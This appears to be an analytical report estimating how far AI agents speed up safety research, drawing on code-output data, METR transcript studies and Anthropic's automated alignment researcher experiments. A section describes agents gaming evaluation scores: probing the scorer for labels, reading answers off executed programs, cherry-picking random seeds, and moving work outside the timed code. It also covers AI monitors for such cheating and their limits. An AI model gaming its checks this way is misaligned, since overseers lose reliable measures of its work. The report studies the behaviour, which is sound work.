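| Near-perfect substitutes (σ = 3) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Every row has the same amount of code, but the rows differ in how researchers came to produce it. If code is a complement to other work, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding and more time on whatever now slows them down. Producing eight times as much code in that shorter time requires each hour of coding to be 23 times as productive. The time saved lets researchers do two thirds more of everything else, which makes up for the low value of the extra code.

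If code can substitute for other research work, researchers spend most of their day coding. Part of the 8x increase in code output then comes from longer hours of coding, so AI must raise output per hour by less than 8x. Researchers also do only a third as much other work as before. The smaller speedup and the lost work lower the overall uplift, but extra code is worth more in this case, which raises it. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that the two effects nearly cancel out.

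They cancel partly by luck. The match is closest when code output has grown e² times, or about 7.4 times, and 8 is near that. If output had grown 16 times, the simplest model would give 4x, while the version with σ = 0.5 would give 3.2x. The argument may therefore already be weaker for Anthropic's current output, since Wilmers and colleagues found in October that commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level.

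If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, even instant coding would only double researchers' output, because the other work used to take half their time. They would then have no reason to write eight times as much code. Kwa takes the 8x as evidence against this extreme case, and that reasoning holds if researchers divide their time sensibly. But a sceptic can conclude from the same 8x that much of the code serves no research purpose, and Kwa concedes that people may write more code simply because doing it with an agent is fun.

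Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than code where mistakes are costly. If low-stakes code used to take half of all coding time, it would now be 22.6 times as fast to write and the rest 2.8 times as fast. The researcher speedup would then fall to 2.49x. It ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x across the shares of coding time that Kwa finds plausible for low-stakes code.

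### Testing the estimate

Varying σ tests only one assumption. Even in the simplest model, the result is much more sensitive to β and to whether a line of code today is worth as much as one in 2024.

| Assumption | Calculation | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding was half the job and code is as good as before | 8^0.5 | 2.83x |
| Coding was 30% of the job | 8^0.3 | 1.87x |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy | (8 ÷ 1.83)^0.5 | 2.09x |
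| Code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it is nearly worthless | (8 ÷ 3)^0.5 | 1.63x |
| The same, and coding was 30% of the job | (8 ÷ 3)^0.3 | 1.34x |

Nobody has published β for Anthropic's researchers, and Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary it. It must differ a lot within safety research. Someone who builds automatically scored evaluations may well have spent more than half of the week on code in 2024, while 30% might be too high for someone who mostly reads transcripts of a model's behaviour and argues about what they mean. With a coding share of 30%, the speedup stays below 2x even if every new line is as good as the old ones.

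The wordiness figure of 1.83 comes from METR's trial of early 2025. Ten developers in that trial finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy", and the trial tested much older models. With this estimate, the version with low- and high-stakes code gives a speedup of 1.84x to 2.08x.

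Kwa has a good argument that wordier code doesn't account for much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output has since more than tripled, yet people who use the newer models don't find them much wordier than the older ones. Most of that later rise must have another cause, unless people have stopped reading the code and so wouldn't notice it getting longer.

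The same argument doesn't work for low-value code, because people can keep finding things to make that they didn't need before. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. That work included dashboards and other "nice-to-have" tools, but also exploratory work and scaling up projects, some of which may have been valuable. The 27% is also a share of work, not of lines of code, and a dashboard can take thousands of lines. The available data therefore neither support nor rule out the guess that half of the code is nearly worthless.

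The main objection to Kwa's conclusion, from Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, rests on this guess. Rush agrees that a 2x speedup for a single researcher is plausible, but objects to becoming so much more confident because of one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, Anthropic's staff are producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code, "and then the argument falls apart". In the table above, that combination gives about 1.6x.

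Rush also questions which people the 8x figure counts. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. The average therefore falls if salespeople start making small tools with Claude and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa thinks a large distortion of this kind is unlikely, but accepts that Anthropic's researchers would have gained less than the 8x implies if the increase came mainly from staff who don't do research.

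The average can also hide large differences between people, even if everyone in it is a researcher. Suppose nine researchers produce three times as much code as before and a tenth produces 53 times as much. The average is 8x, but the simplest model gives 1.7x for each of the nine and 7.3x for the tenth, or 2.3x on average. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how unevenly its code output has grown, but very uneven growth is quite possible, since at OpenAI the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than ten times as much computing on agents as the median researcher.

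Kwa replies that each source of error is plausible, but that a speedup below 2x would require a very large effect from at least one of them and little help from AI with anything except coding. Kwa considers this unlikely and settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone. The point about other work is the stronger one, because the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with it at all. If AI also makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the starting estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x, and Rush's 1.6x becomes about 1.9x.

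The first half is harder to accept. In the simplest model, the speedup falls below 2x if wordiness and low-value code together account for more than half of the new output. Code that is 1.5 times as wordy, with a third of it worthless, would be enough. Neither effect is very large, and nobody has measured either one for current models. Rush's assumptions also give about the same speedup as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for all work at Anthropic, though agreement between two guesses isn't much support for either.

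So the 8x figure supports a real speedup for people whose job is largely code, but it is compatible with anything from about 1.5x to 3x. To narrow the range, someone has to look at the code. Anthropic could take samples from 2024 and 2026, have an agent remove every line that isn't needed to keep the same behaviour, and compare how much is left. A safety team could do this with its own repository in a few days. It could also list the tools and scripts it merged three months ago and count how many anyone has used in the past month, instead of guessing how much code is worthless.

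## Judging the data from evaluation and interpretability teams

The work records from Anthropic and OpenAI cover whole companies or research organisations, and the published totals don't separate safety teams from the rest. METR's staff mostly work on evaluations, so their records are closer to what a safety team needs. In January 2026, seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which are logs of what a person typed and what the agent did. Amy Deng published an analysis of them that February in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates. Her analysis is probably the most detailed public record of AI help at an evaluation organisation.

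### How METR estimated both times

Deng calculated a time savings factor by dividing the estimated time a set of AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI by the time people spent on them with AI. This is the speedup on new tasks, but only for work people did with Claude Code.

METR estimated the time people spent working with AI by splitting each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was writing to three agents. If someone starts an agent, leaves it alone for an hour and then replies, the hour adds about 20 minutes. That is fair if she did something else in between, but if she spent the hour reading the agent's code, the method misses 40 minutes of her work and the factor comes out too high. The method can also overcount, because a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

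Nobody could observe how long the work would have taken without AI, so METR estimated it with an LLM judge, a language model used to grade or estimate something. GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts, keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful output. METR told it to give no credit for rejected or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced, corrections that counts of merged code lack.

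METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four people estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge was usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimate. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but it would be the same if the judge had doubled every estimate. The judge gave a longer time than the person in most of the 34 cases. The human estimates are also guesses. METR thinks the method can distinguish a factor of 1x from 10x or 100x, but most plans need finer estimates.

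| Staff member | Hours a day with Claude Code | Main agents running at once | Time savings factor | Speedup over the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.32 | 11.6x | 11.6x |
| B | 4.1 | 1.52 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 3.9 | 1.40 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 2.0 | 1.17 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 3.0 | 1.19 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

METR's published range of about 1.5x to 13x is wider than the range in the table because it allows for chance variation from day to day. The last column, which isn't METR's, assumes an eight-hour day in which AI speeds up only the work in Claude Code, and it treats A's 11.3 hours as his whole day. Person E, for example, spends three hours on work that would have taken ten and five hours on everything else. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 15 hours, so the speedup is 15 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9x. The median falls from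 3.9x to 1.9x.

Person A accounts for about half of the hours and roughly 70% of the estimated work. Pooling everyone's hours would give a factor of about 8, but excluding his would lower it to about 4.4.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Deng calls each person's factor a soft upper bound on how much AI raised their productivity, partly because of Cadillac tasks. The person who estimated eight transcripts said they wouldn't have done three and a half of the eight pull requests without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time. If it was worth nothing, a factor of 4x would shrink to about 2.1x. It was probably worth something, but we can't tell how much from one person's eight pull requests.

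The judge also misses some failures because it reads each transcript separately. If someone abandons a session without complaint and starts again in a new one, the judge may credit both attempts. And it estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take by hand, whereas METR's staff tend to work on tasks they are already good at and would have finished sooner.

The bound is "soft" because someone could gain more than their factor if AI helps them even more outside Claude Code, for example in chat conversations about a research design. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

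METR also asked several staff members, at the end of the day or the next morning, how many times faster they had done that day's Claude Code work than they would have without it. Every answer was below the judge's central estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% interval. Cadillac tasks can't explain the difference, because the staff and the judge were estimating the same thing for the same tasks. The judge's tendency to overestimate how long work would take without AI can explain at least part of it. If a specialist would have needed two hours for a job and the judge estimates three, its speedup factor is one and a half times too high.

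The staff may also have guessed too low, as they may have in METR's survey, where they gave the lowest answers of any group. Still, when the judge and an experienced user disagree, the lower figure is safer for planning.

### What running several agents adds

The staff members who ran more agents at once generally had higher factors. Person A often has more than ten terminal sessions open and switches between projects while his agents work. He writes detailed plans and tells the agents how to check their own output, which sometimes lets them run for one to three hours without him.

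The number of agents can't account for his whole lead. He averaged 2.2 times as many main agents as G, but his factor was 5.5 times G's. Long unattended runs may explain some of the rest, because they add output while adding almost nothing to the time METR counts. He may also have had more work of the kind that agents can do alone. Seven people are too few to separate these explanations.

The other doubt is whether all the work the agents did was worth the time it would have taken a human. In A's most extreme session, with a factor of 196x, he typed two messages asking an agent to assess 23 knowledge-graph tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take a human 13 hours, but a person working by hand might well have assessed only four promising tools. METR found that A's mean and median factors per session were fairly close, so a few extreme sessions don't explain his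 result. However, many ordinary sessions could contain smaller amounts of similar extra work.

METR's first developer trial had people complete one issue at a time, so it couldn't capture a gain from running several agents in parallel. Deng suggests that future trials let people work on several issues at once, or give them larger ones. A safety team could run an easier test. It could randomly choose days on which each person may run only one agent, then compare what they finish on those days with what they finish on other days. People who would refuse to give up AI might accept that limit.

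### A rehearsal with stronger agents

In March 2026, Kwa (2026) described a two-hour game about how METR would work with much better agents. A manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities. They pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, which METR expected in 12 to 18 months, while the rest of the world kept the technology of February 2026. Over two simulated days, they wrote their own and their agents' actions into a spreadsheet. Kwa ran the game and decided how well the agents did on hard-to-verify work.

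Most of the players guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as with the real tools of February 2026, though Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated these guesses. If they are right, they suggest that researchers' speed grows much more slowly than the agents' time horizon. The imagined agents had 17 times the horizon of the real ones, so a 3x gain would mean that each doubling of the horizon makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

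The players soon ran short of things that agents couldn't supply. Tom Cunningham, one of the researchers, needed comments from other people and results from new runs. Nate Rush began by directing agents to improve METR's system for collecting data from human participants, but on the second day he was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Choosing and organising work also became harder. When an agent can carry out an idea almost as fast as someone can describe it, it makes sense to try the best three ideas at once, but then somebody has to keep track of three projects.

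Two simulated days are too short to include the longest delays, so Kwa also sketched a whole future project, an evaluation of whether several AI agents can sabotage research together. Agents build it in three hours, when the same job would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. The sketch then includes:

- 5 days to run the evaluation on public models
- 6 days for contractors to check a sample of the results
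- 10 days to get access to an unreleased model
- 5 days of review by METR's leadership
- 14 days of review by the laboratory that made the model

Some of these steps overlap, and the project takes about 42 days from start to finish. The agents work for about eight hours of that, not counting the evaluation runs. Even if the agents' work took no time, the project would finish less than 1% sooner.

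People would adapt, as Kwa expects. They could run several projects side by side, or start long experiments before knowing whether they need them. Cunningham suggests having agents predict reviewers' comments and survey results, to improve a draft before anyone else sees it. These changes would help a researcher finish more projects in a year, but they would do less for someone waiting for one particular result, because the laboratory would still take 14 days.

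### What interpretability teams report

Interpretability teams have said more about what agents can do than about how much time they save. Goodfire's account is a self-report based on several months of using 2025 agents, and it gives no speedup figure. In its most impressive example, Goodfire gave its agent a model trained on DNA, a tool for extracting the model's features and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already published the same feature, so the agent's answer was easier to check than a new discovery would be.

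Goodfire also found that research suits parallel agents better than software development does. Agents studying the same open question may try different approaches, while agents writing the same software feature waste effort and may break one another's work. If the research agents all reach the same conclusion, that is some evidence for it, though weaker than agreement between independent researchers, because copies of one model may share the same mistake. Goodfire sometimes has a second model review the work, and in one case GPT-5 caught an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

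*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports what individual teams asked Claude Code to do in August 2025, not how fast they worked. The Alignment & Safety team used 7.5% of its sessions for front-end development (the code behind what people see on a screen), the highest share of any team, and often did so to visualise data. This suggests that some of the benefit went into new work, like the dashboards in earlier examples, but it doesn't show how fast the work in the other 92.5% of sessions was done.

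Staff interviews from the same study are self-reports from across the company. One person sent throwaway research code "straight to Claude" but kept conceptually difficult work and design problems for themselves. Some people said they spent significantly more time on certain tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up and understand code they hadn't written.

In a widely shared anecdote from general AI research, quoted by Willison (2026) in February, Dimitris Papailiopoulos said he used to explore a new question by clumsily putting something together or asking a student to run a short test. He now gets a first answer using Claude Code and a few days on graphics processors. This could greatly speed up deciding which ideas deserve more work, but a first answer can be wrong, and following it up may take as long as before.

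*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers can also automate some of the work of evaluating the results. The speaker's group asks an agent for its plan, code and findings, then checks whether the code follows the plan and whether another agent can reproduce the work. These checks would catch an agent that claims to have run an experiment it never ran, but they could still pass a well-executed experiment that doesn't support its conclusion.

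Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards research that could help safety work within 18 months. That includes investigating why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was "thinking" when it acted. Unlike the ribosomal RNA feature, these questions have no published answers to check against, so Goodfire's success in 2025 is a poor guide to how much agents speed up this work.

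METR's seven people also can't represent evaluation teams elsewhere. Comparable records from the UK AI Security Institute or Apollo Research, which also evaluate models, would be more useful than another month of METR's transcripts.

### Whether the developer trials carry over

There is little direct data, and results from trials of open-source developers may not carry over to safety research. METR's first trial measured a slowdown (a speedup of 0.84x), but several likely causes of that slowdown are weaker in safety research.

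| Feature | Developers in METR's first trial | Much of safety research | Likely effect on the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and size of the code | Ten years old, 1.1 million lines on average | Short scripts and new notebooks | Higher |
| Familiarity with the code | Five years on the project | Often new code for each experiment | Higher |
| Unwritten knowledge | Reasons behind old code | Failed ideas, hunches, talks with colleagues | Lower, as in the trial |
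| Quality standards | Tests, documentation, style rules | Often none for exploratory code | Higher for exploration |
| Waiting for training runs | Rarely important | Hours to weeks | Little change per working hour, lower per calendar day |
| Checking results | Tests and reviewers | Often no clear test | Lower |

In a small, new experiment, an agent has less code to misunderstand or damage. This advantage disappears when a team works in a large training system or on evaluation software that it has maintained for years. Interpretability work also relies on specialised libraries. Agents make more mistakes with these than with popular ones, which somewhat reduces the gain in speed.

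**Familiarity.** Researchers starting a new experiment don't have five years of practice with its code, so the agent saves them more time. But they may know the research question extremely well, and much of that knowledge is hard to pass on. Goodfire points out that research depends more on such knowledge than development does, since a developer can often work from the current code alone. One employee told Anthropic that this "cold start problem" was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude. Agents are therefore likely to save more time on coding an experiment than on choosing the next one.

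**Quality standards.** An exploratory script doesn't need documentation or a consistent style, so a researcher can accept code that an open-source project would send back. An evaluation that a company will use to decide whether to release a model needs much more care. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the test in which six recent models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The test measured quality, not speed, but fixing substandard work takes people time.

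Suppose an experiment takes two days to code and three days to train, and an agent makes the coding four times as fast. If the researcher works on something else during training, her working time falls from two days to half a day, a 4x speedup. The result arrives after three and a half days instead of five, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Both figures are correct, but the second matters more to a team that needs the result before it can choose its next experiment.

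The need to check an agent's work is the strongest reason to expect a smaller gain, especially in interpretability. For example, an experiment done by hand might take six hours of coding and two of interpreting the results. If an agent cuts the coding to one hour and automatic tests can confirm that the experiment was sound, the job takes three hours instead of eight, a speedup of 2.7x. If the researcher has to spend two extra hours checking for bugs and misleading results, the speedup is 1.6x. A mistake she misses could waste far more than the five hours saved on coding.

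Other sciences have the same difficulty. The Decoder reported on case studies in which agents improved scientific software. The agents worked fast when the task was clear, but they were poor judges of whether the science was right and often expressed full confidence in code that had errors. Goodfire is more hopeful about research, saying that an unchecked experiment needn't hold up work on related questions, while a large program that nobody understands makes every later change harder. That is true of side experiments, but not when the next step depends on the unchecked result.

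Anthropic argues that its staff may avoid the causes of the slowdown METR found by choosing what to delegate, since they tend to do the kinds of work AI did badly in the trial themselves. METR's developers could also choose when to use AI, and they still lost time. Anthropic's staff may well choose better, but nobody measured this.

Nobody has measured how much each feature in the table matters, so the features can't be added up. They do suggest that the first trial's figure is too low for building a small, automatically scored evaluation, even with the tools of early 2025. For an open interpretability question, most of the uncertainty is about checking, and the developer trials provide little evidence on that. The second trial's figures are a slightly better starting point because they come from newer tools, but Becker and colleagues consider its data unreliable.

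### No trial with safety researchers

No randomised trial comparing safety researchers with and without AI appears to have been published by early December 2026. METR's November pilot on a fine-tuning script comes closest, but everyone in it had AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared 28 experienced researchers with agents working on the same alignment problems. This tests whether agents can replace researchers on a task, not how much agents speed researchers up.

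Companies could fill some of the gap with data they already have, but confidentiality limits what outsiders see. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. A safety team's records would probably reveal less about how to build stronger models, so publishing them should be easier.

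Deng proposes testing the transcript method against a randomised trial. A safety team could take 20 or 30 ordinary tasks, randomly choose half to do without AI, and compare the time those took with an LLM judge's estimates. If the judge estimated ten hours for work that took five, the team would know to halve the speedup factors from its transcripts, at least for similar tasks. People would have to write down the tasks before the draw and do every one they drew. Otherwise the team would repeat METR's problem, in which developers held back the work they least wanted to do without AI.

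## Judging experiments in which agents do alignment research

Trials, surveys and work records measure people who work with AI. Other experiments give agents a research problem to work on alone. In the best-known one, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents scored far higher than two researchers who had spent a week on the same problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating research with a measurable outcome is already practical. That is fair for problems like the one they chose, but their result doesn't measure how much faster alignment research has become.

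### A weak model teaching a strong one

Wen and colleagues had a small language model (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) teach a more capable one (Qwen3-4B-Base), as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On their main dataset, the teacher labels which of two chatbot replies is better, often incorrectly. The problem is to train the student on these labels so that it outperforms the teacher.

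The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

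The agents devised the methods themselves. One method, which recovered 0.93, searched the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates true from false. It then gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. The agents also succeeded in some directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

People did influence the search a little by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 0.7 of the gap, almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Chance could explain part of the difference, since there was only one team of nine in each condition. But a few lines of human guidance may have added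 more than a quarter of the gap to what the agents recovered.

### Why 97% against 23% is not a speedup

Dividing 0.97 by 0.23 gives about 4.2, but this is a ratio of scores, and a speedup is a ratio of times. To calculate a speedup, we would need to know how long the two researchers would have taken to reach 0.97. They stopped after a week, and they might have reached it in a month or not at all.

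The agents also put in more hours than the two researchers, 800 compared with about 112 if the researchers worked eight-hour days. The researchers tuned existing methods. The agents could start from the researchers' code for those methods and could also invent new ones.

The comparison leaves out most of the human work. People chose the problem, and Anthropic says they deliberately picked one that is "unusually well-suited to automation". They picked two models with a large gap between them, both small enough to train in under two hours. They built the datasets, removed patterns that an agent could exploit, and set up the scoring. Afterwards they worked out which results were genuine. Nobody has published how many hours this work took.

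Suppose people need 300 hours to set up such a problem, 112 hours to search for a method and 50 hours to check the result. If agents do the whole search, human time falls from 462 hours to 350, a speedup of 1.3x. If the team can reuse the set-up for ten searches, human time falls from 1,920 hours to 800, a speedup of 2.4x. The gain depends heavily on how many times a team can reuse a scoring system before the agents learn its quirks.

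The agents could also get a score from a server at any time. Researchers can't do this for most safety questions, such as whether a model will stay honest over months of use.

To test whether the methods work elsewhere, the researchers applied the agents' two best methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the best human-tuned method recovered on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

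Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up it had recovered 0.78, so the best method may never have been tried at that scale. The researchers suspect they adapted the method they tested badly. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer, but the April experiment produced no measurable improvement in a model that people use.

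### The August follow-up

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on small open models. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents.

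The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment gave. However, the check for other damage was lenient. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to rule out chance.

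In the follow-up's larger human comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven faults they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

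Anthropic's chart for deception makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it is. It shows the agents closing 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the researchers closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. For a team that needs one good method, the best human proposal is a more relevant comparison, and Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than that proposal.

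The 112 hours of human work in April would have cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. The agents therefore got a far better score for about the same money, not counting the cost of building the scoring system.

In the most striking test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent worked directly on the production model, whereas in April a method found on small models had to carry over to one.

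However, the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covers only those ten faults. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say the finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment". They also dropped "Reliably" from the title and limited its claim to "well-characterized" failures.

### How the agents gamed the score

In both experiments, some agents raised the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues describe several ways they did this in April:

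- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents changed a single prediction, resubmitted it and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.
- Others trained the same model with many random starting values and kept the luckiest.

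None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic found and disqualified the entries that cheated. But the agents could still check their progress against the test data as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and coding are cleaner evidence, because the agents developed those methods on other data.

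In August, an AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score, and none of the flagged methods was among the winners. The monitor may have missed some cheating, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because when Opus 4.8 plans to cheat, it still tends to write this down in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models might not.

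*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives reason to doubt monitors. It tested whether models could find the exact commands an agent had used to cheat, using records from 13 research tasks, one of them based on Anthropic's April problem. The typical record had 264 commands, of which one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. In most of the records, the researchers had inserted the cheats themselves, so natural ones may be easier or harder to find. But people can't yet leave this checking to a model, and the hours they spend on it reduce the speedup.

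Li and colleagues reused the April problem but did not test the 0.97 result. No one appears to have published an independent replication of that result by early December 2026.

### Faster training code and better next steps

Anthropic has also tested two smaller parts of research. In the first test, a model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks.

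| Model | How many times faster the code ran |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52x |
| A skilled person, after four to eight hours | 4x |

These factors measure how much faster the code runs, so they are not speedups in a researcher's work. Anthropic also warns that they depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. The trend is more informative. On this one task, the models went from slightly below a person's result to far above it in less than a year.

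Every attempt gets a numerical score, as with METR's fine-tuning script, so the test can be abused in the same way as the April problem. In some runs, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that was being timed, and Anthropic excluded those runs. On another optimisation job, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. By September 2026, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of these tests, and Anthropic no longer ran them for a new model.

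The second test comes closer to measuring judgement. It uses the 129 moments mentioned earlier, when a researcher took a detour during a real investigation. For each one, a model was given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. An LLM judge, which was also given the outcome of the session, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

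In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. It could see that the researcher's step had worked, so it may have judged the suggestions too harshly. Even so, the two results together give a very different impression from the 64% alone.

Suppose a researcher always followed the model's suggestion. It would be better than her own choice in 64% of the cases where she was about to make a mistake and in 20% of the cases where she wasn't. For the suggestions to be better than her choices half the time overall, more than two thirds of her decisions would have to be mistakes. She could do better by asking for a suggestion only when she was about to make a mistake, but recognising those moments takes the same judgement that the model is supposed to supply.

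### Work with a score and work without one

The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) has useful terms for this difference. It calls a task crisp if success is easy to verify and experts agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those where people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave in use.

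Results from outside testers fit this division. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, and Anthropic published the work. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. It performed below expert level on an open-ended research task that included a written report, and on a set of conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model was especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plentiful feedback, but still below experts in research judgement.

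A single project usually contains both kinds of work. Once a team has a trusted benchmark for hallucination, an agent can try hundreds of ways to improve the score. But the team can't tell from the scores whether the benchmark captures the hallucinations that matter. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise.

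Agents are not yet good at designing such evaluations alone. Li and colleagues had an agent build benchmarks for research agents, with varying amounts of human direction. They then ran the benchmarks on Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build them. A high score means the benchmark was too easy to reveal much about a strong model.

| Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score out of 100 |
|---|---|
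| None (the agent chose the subject) | 98 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 83 and 91 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 66 and 84 |

The last two rows cover the same two benchmarks, one about replies to peer reviewers and one about research ideas that had already failed. Only one run had no human direction, and each benchmark had ten tasks, so the exact differences mean little. But detailed direction helped on both subjects, and a one-sentence brief helped less. This suggests that agents will save a team that builds evaluations more time on writing and running the tasks than on deciding what the tasks should test.

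### The case that judgement will follow

Anthropic argues that models may eventually acquire research taste, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test took about five months. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, researchers need brilliant judgement less often than they think.

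Agents may also make up for poor research taste by running many experiments, since an agent that can test a hundred ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one is best. In the August study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups reached similar scores. This shows that a specific suggestion from an experienced researcher added little on these problems. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups of agents had read the same human-written literature.

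Better methods for weak-to-strong supervision might help directly. Anthropic hopes researchers could use them to train agents to judge work that people find hard to verify, such as planning a research project.

The weakness in this case is that most of its evidence comes from problems that already had a score. Making many attempts at a problem raises the chance of finding something that works, but without a reliable score it also raises the chance of finding something that only looks as if it works.

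### The case that judgement will lag

Bowkis and colleagues first point out that a model can practise a crisp task millions of times against a checker, whereas on a hard-to-judge task, the training signal is usually a person's approval. If people approve of certain mistakes, the model learns to make them, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. This can happen even if the model has no hidden aims and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

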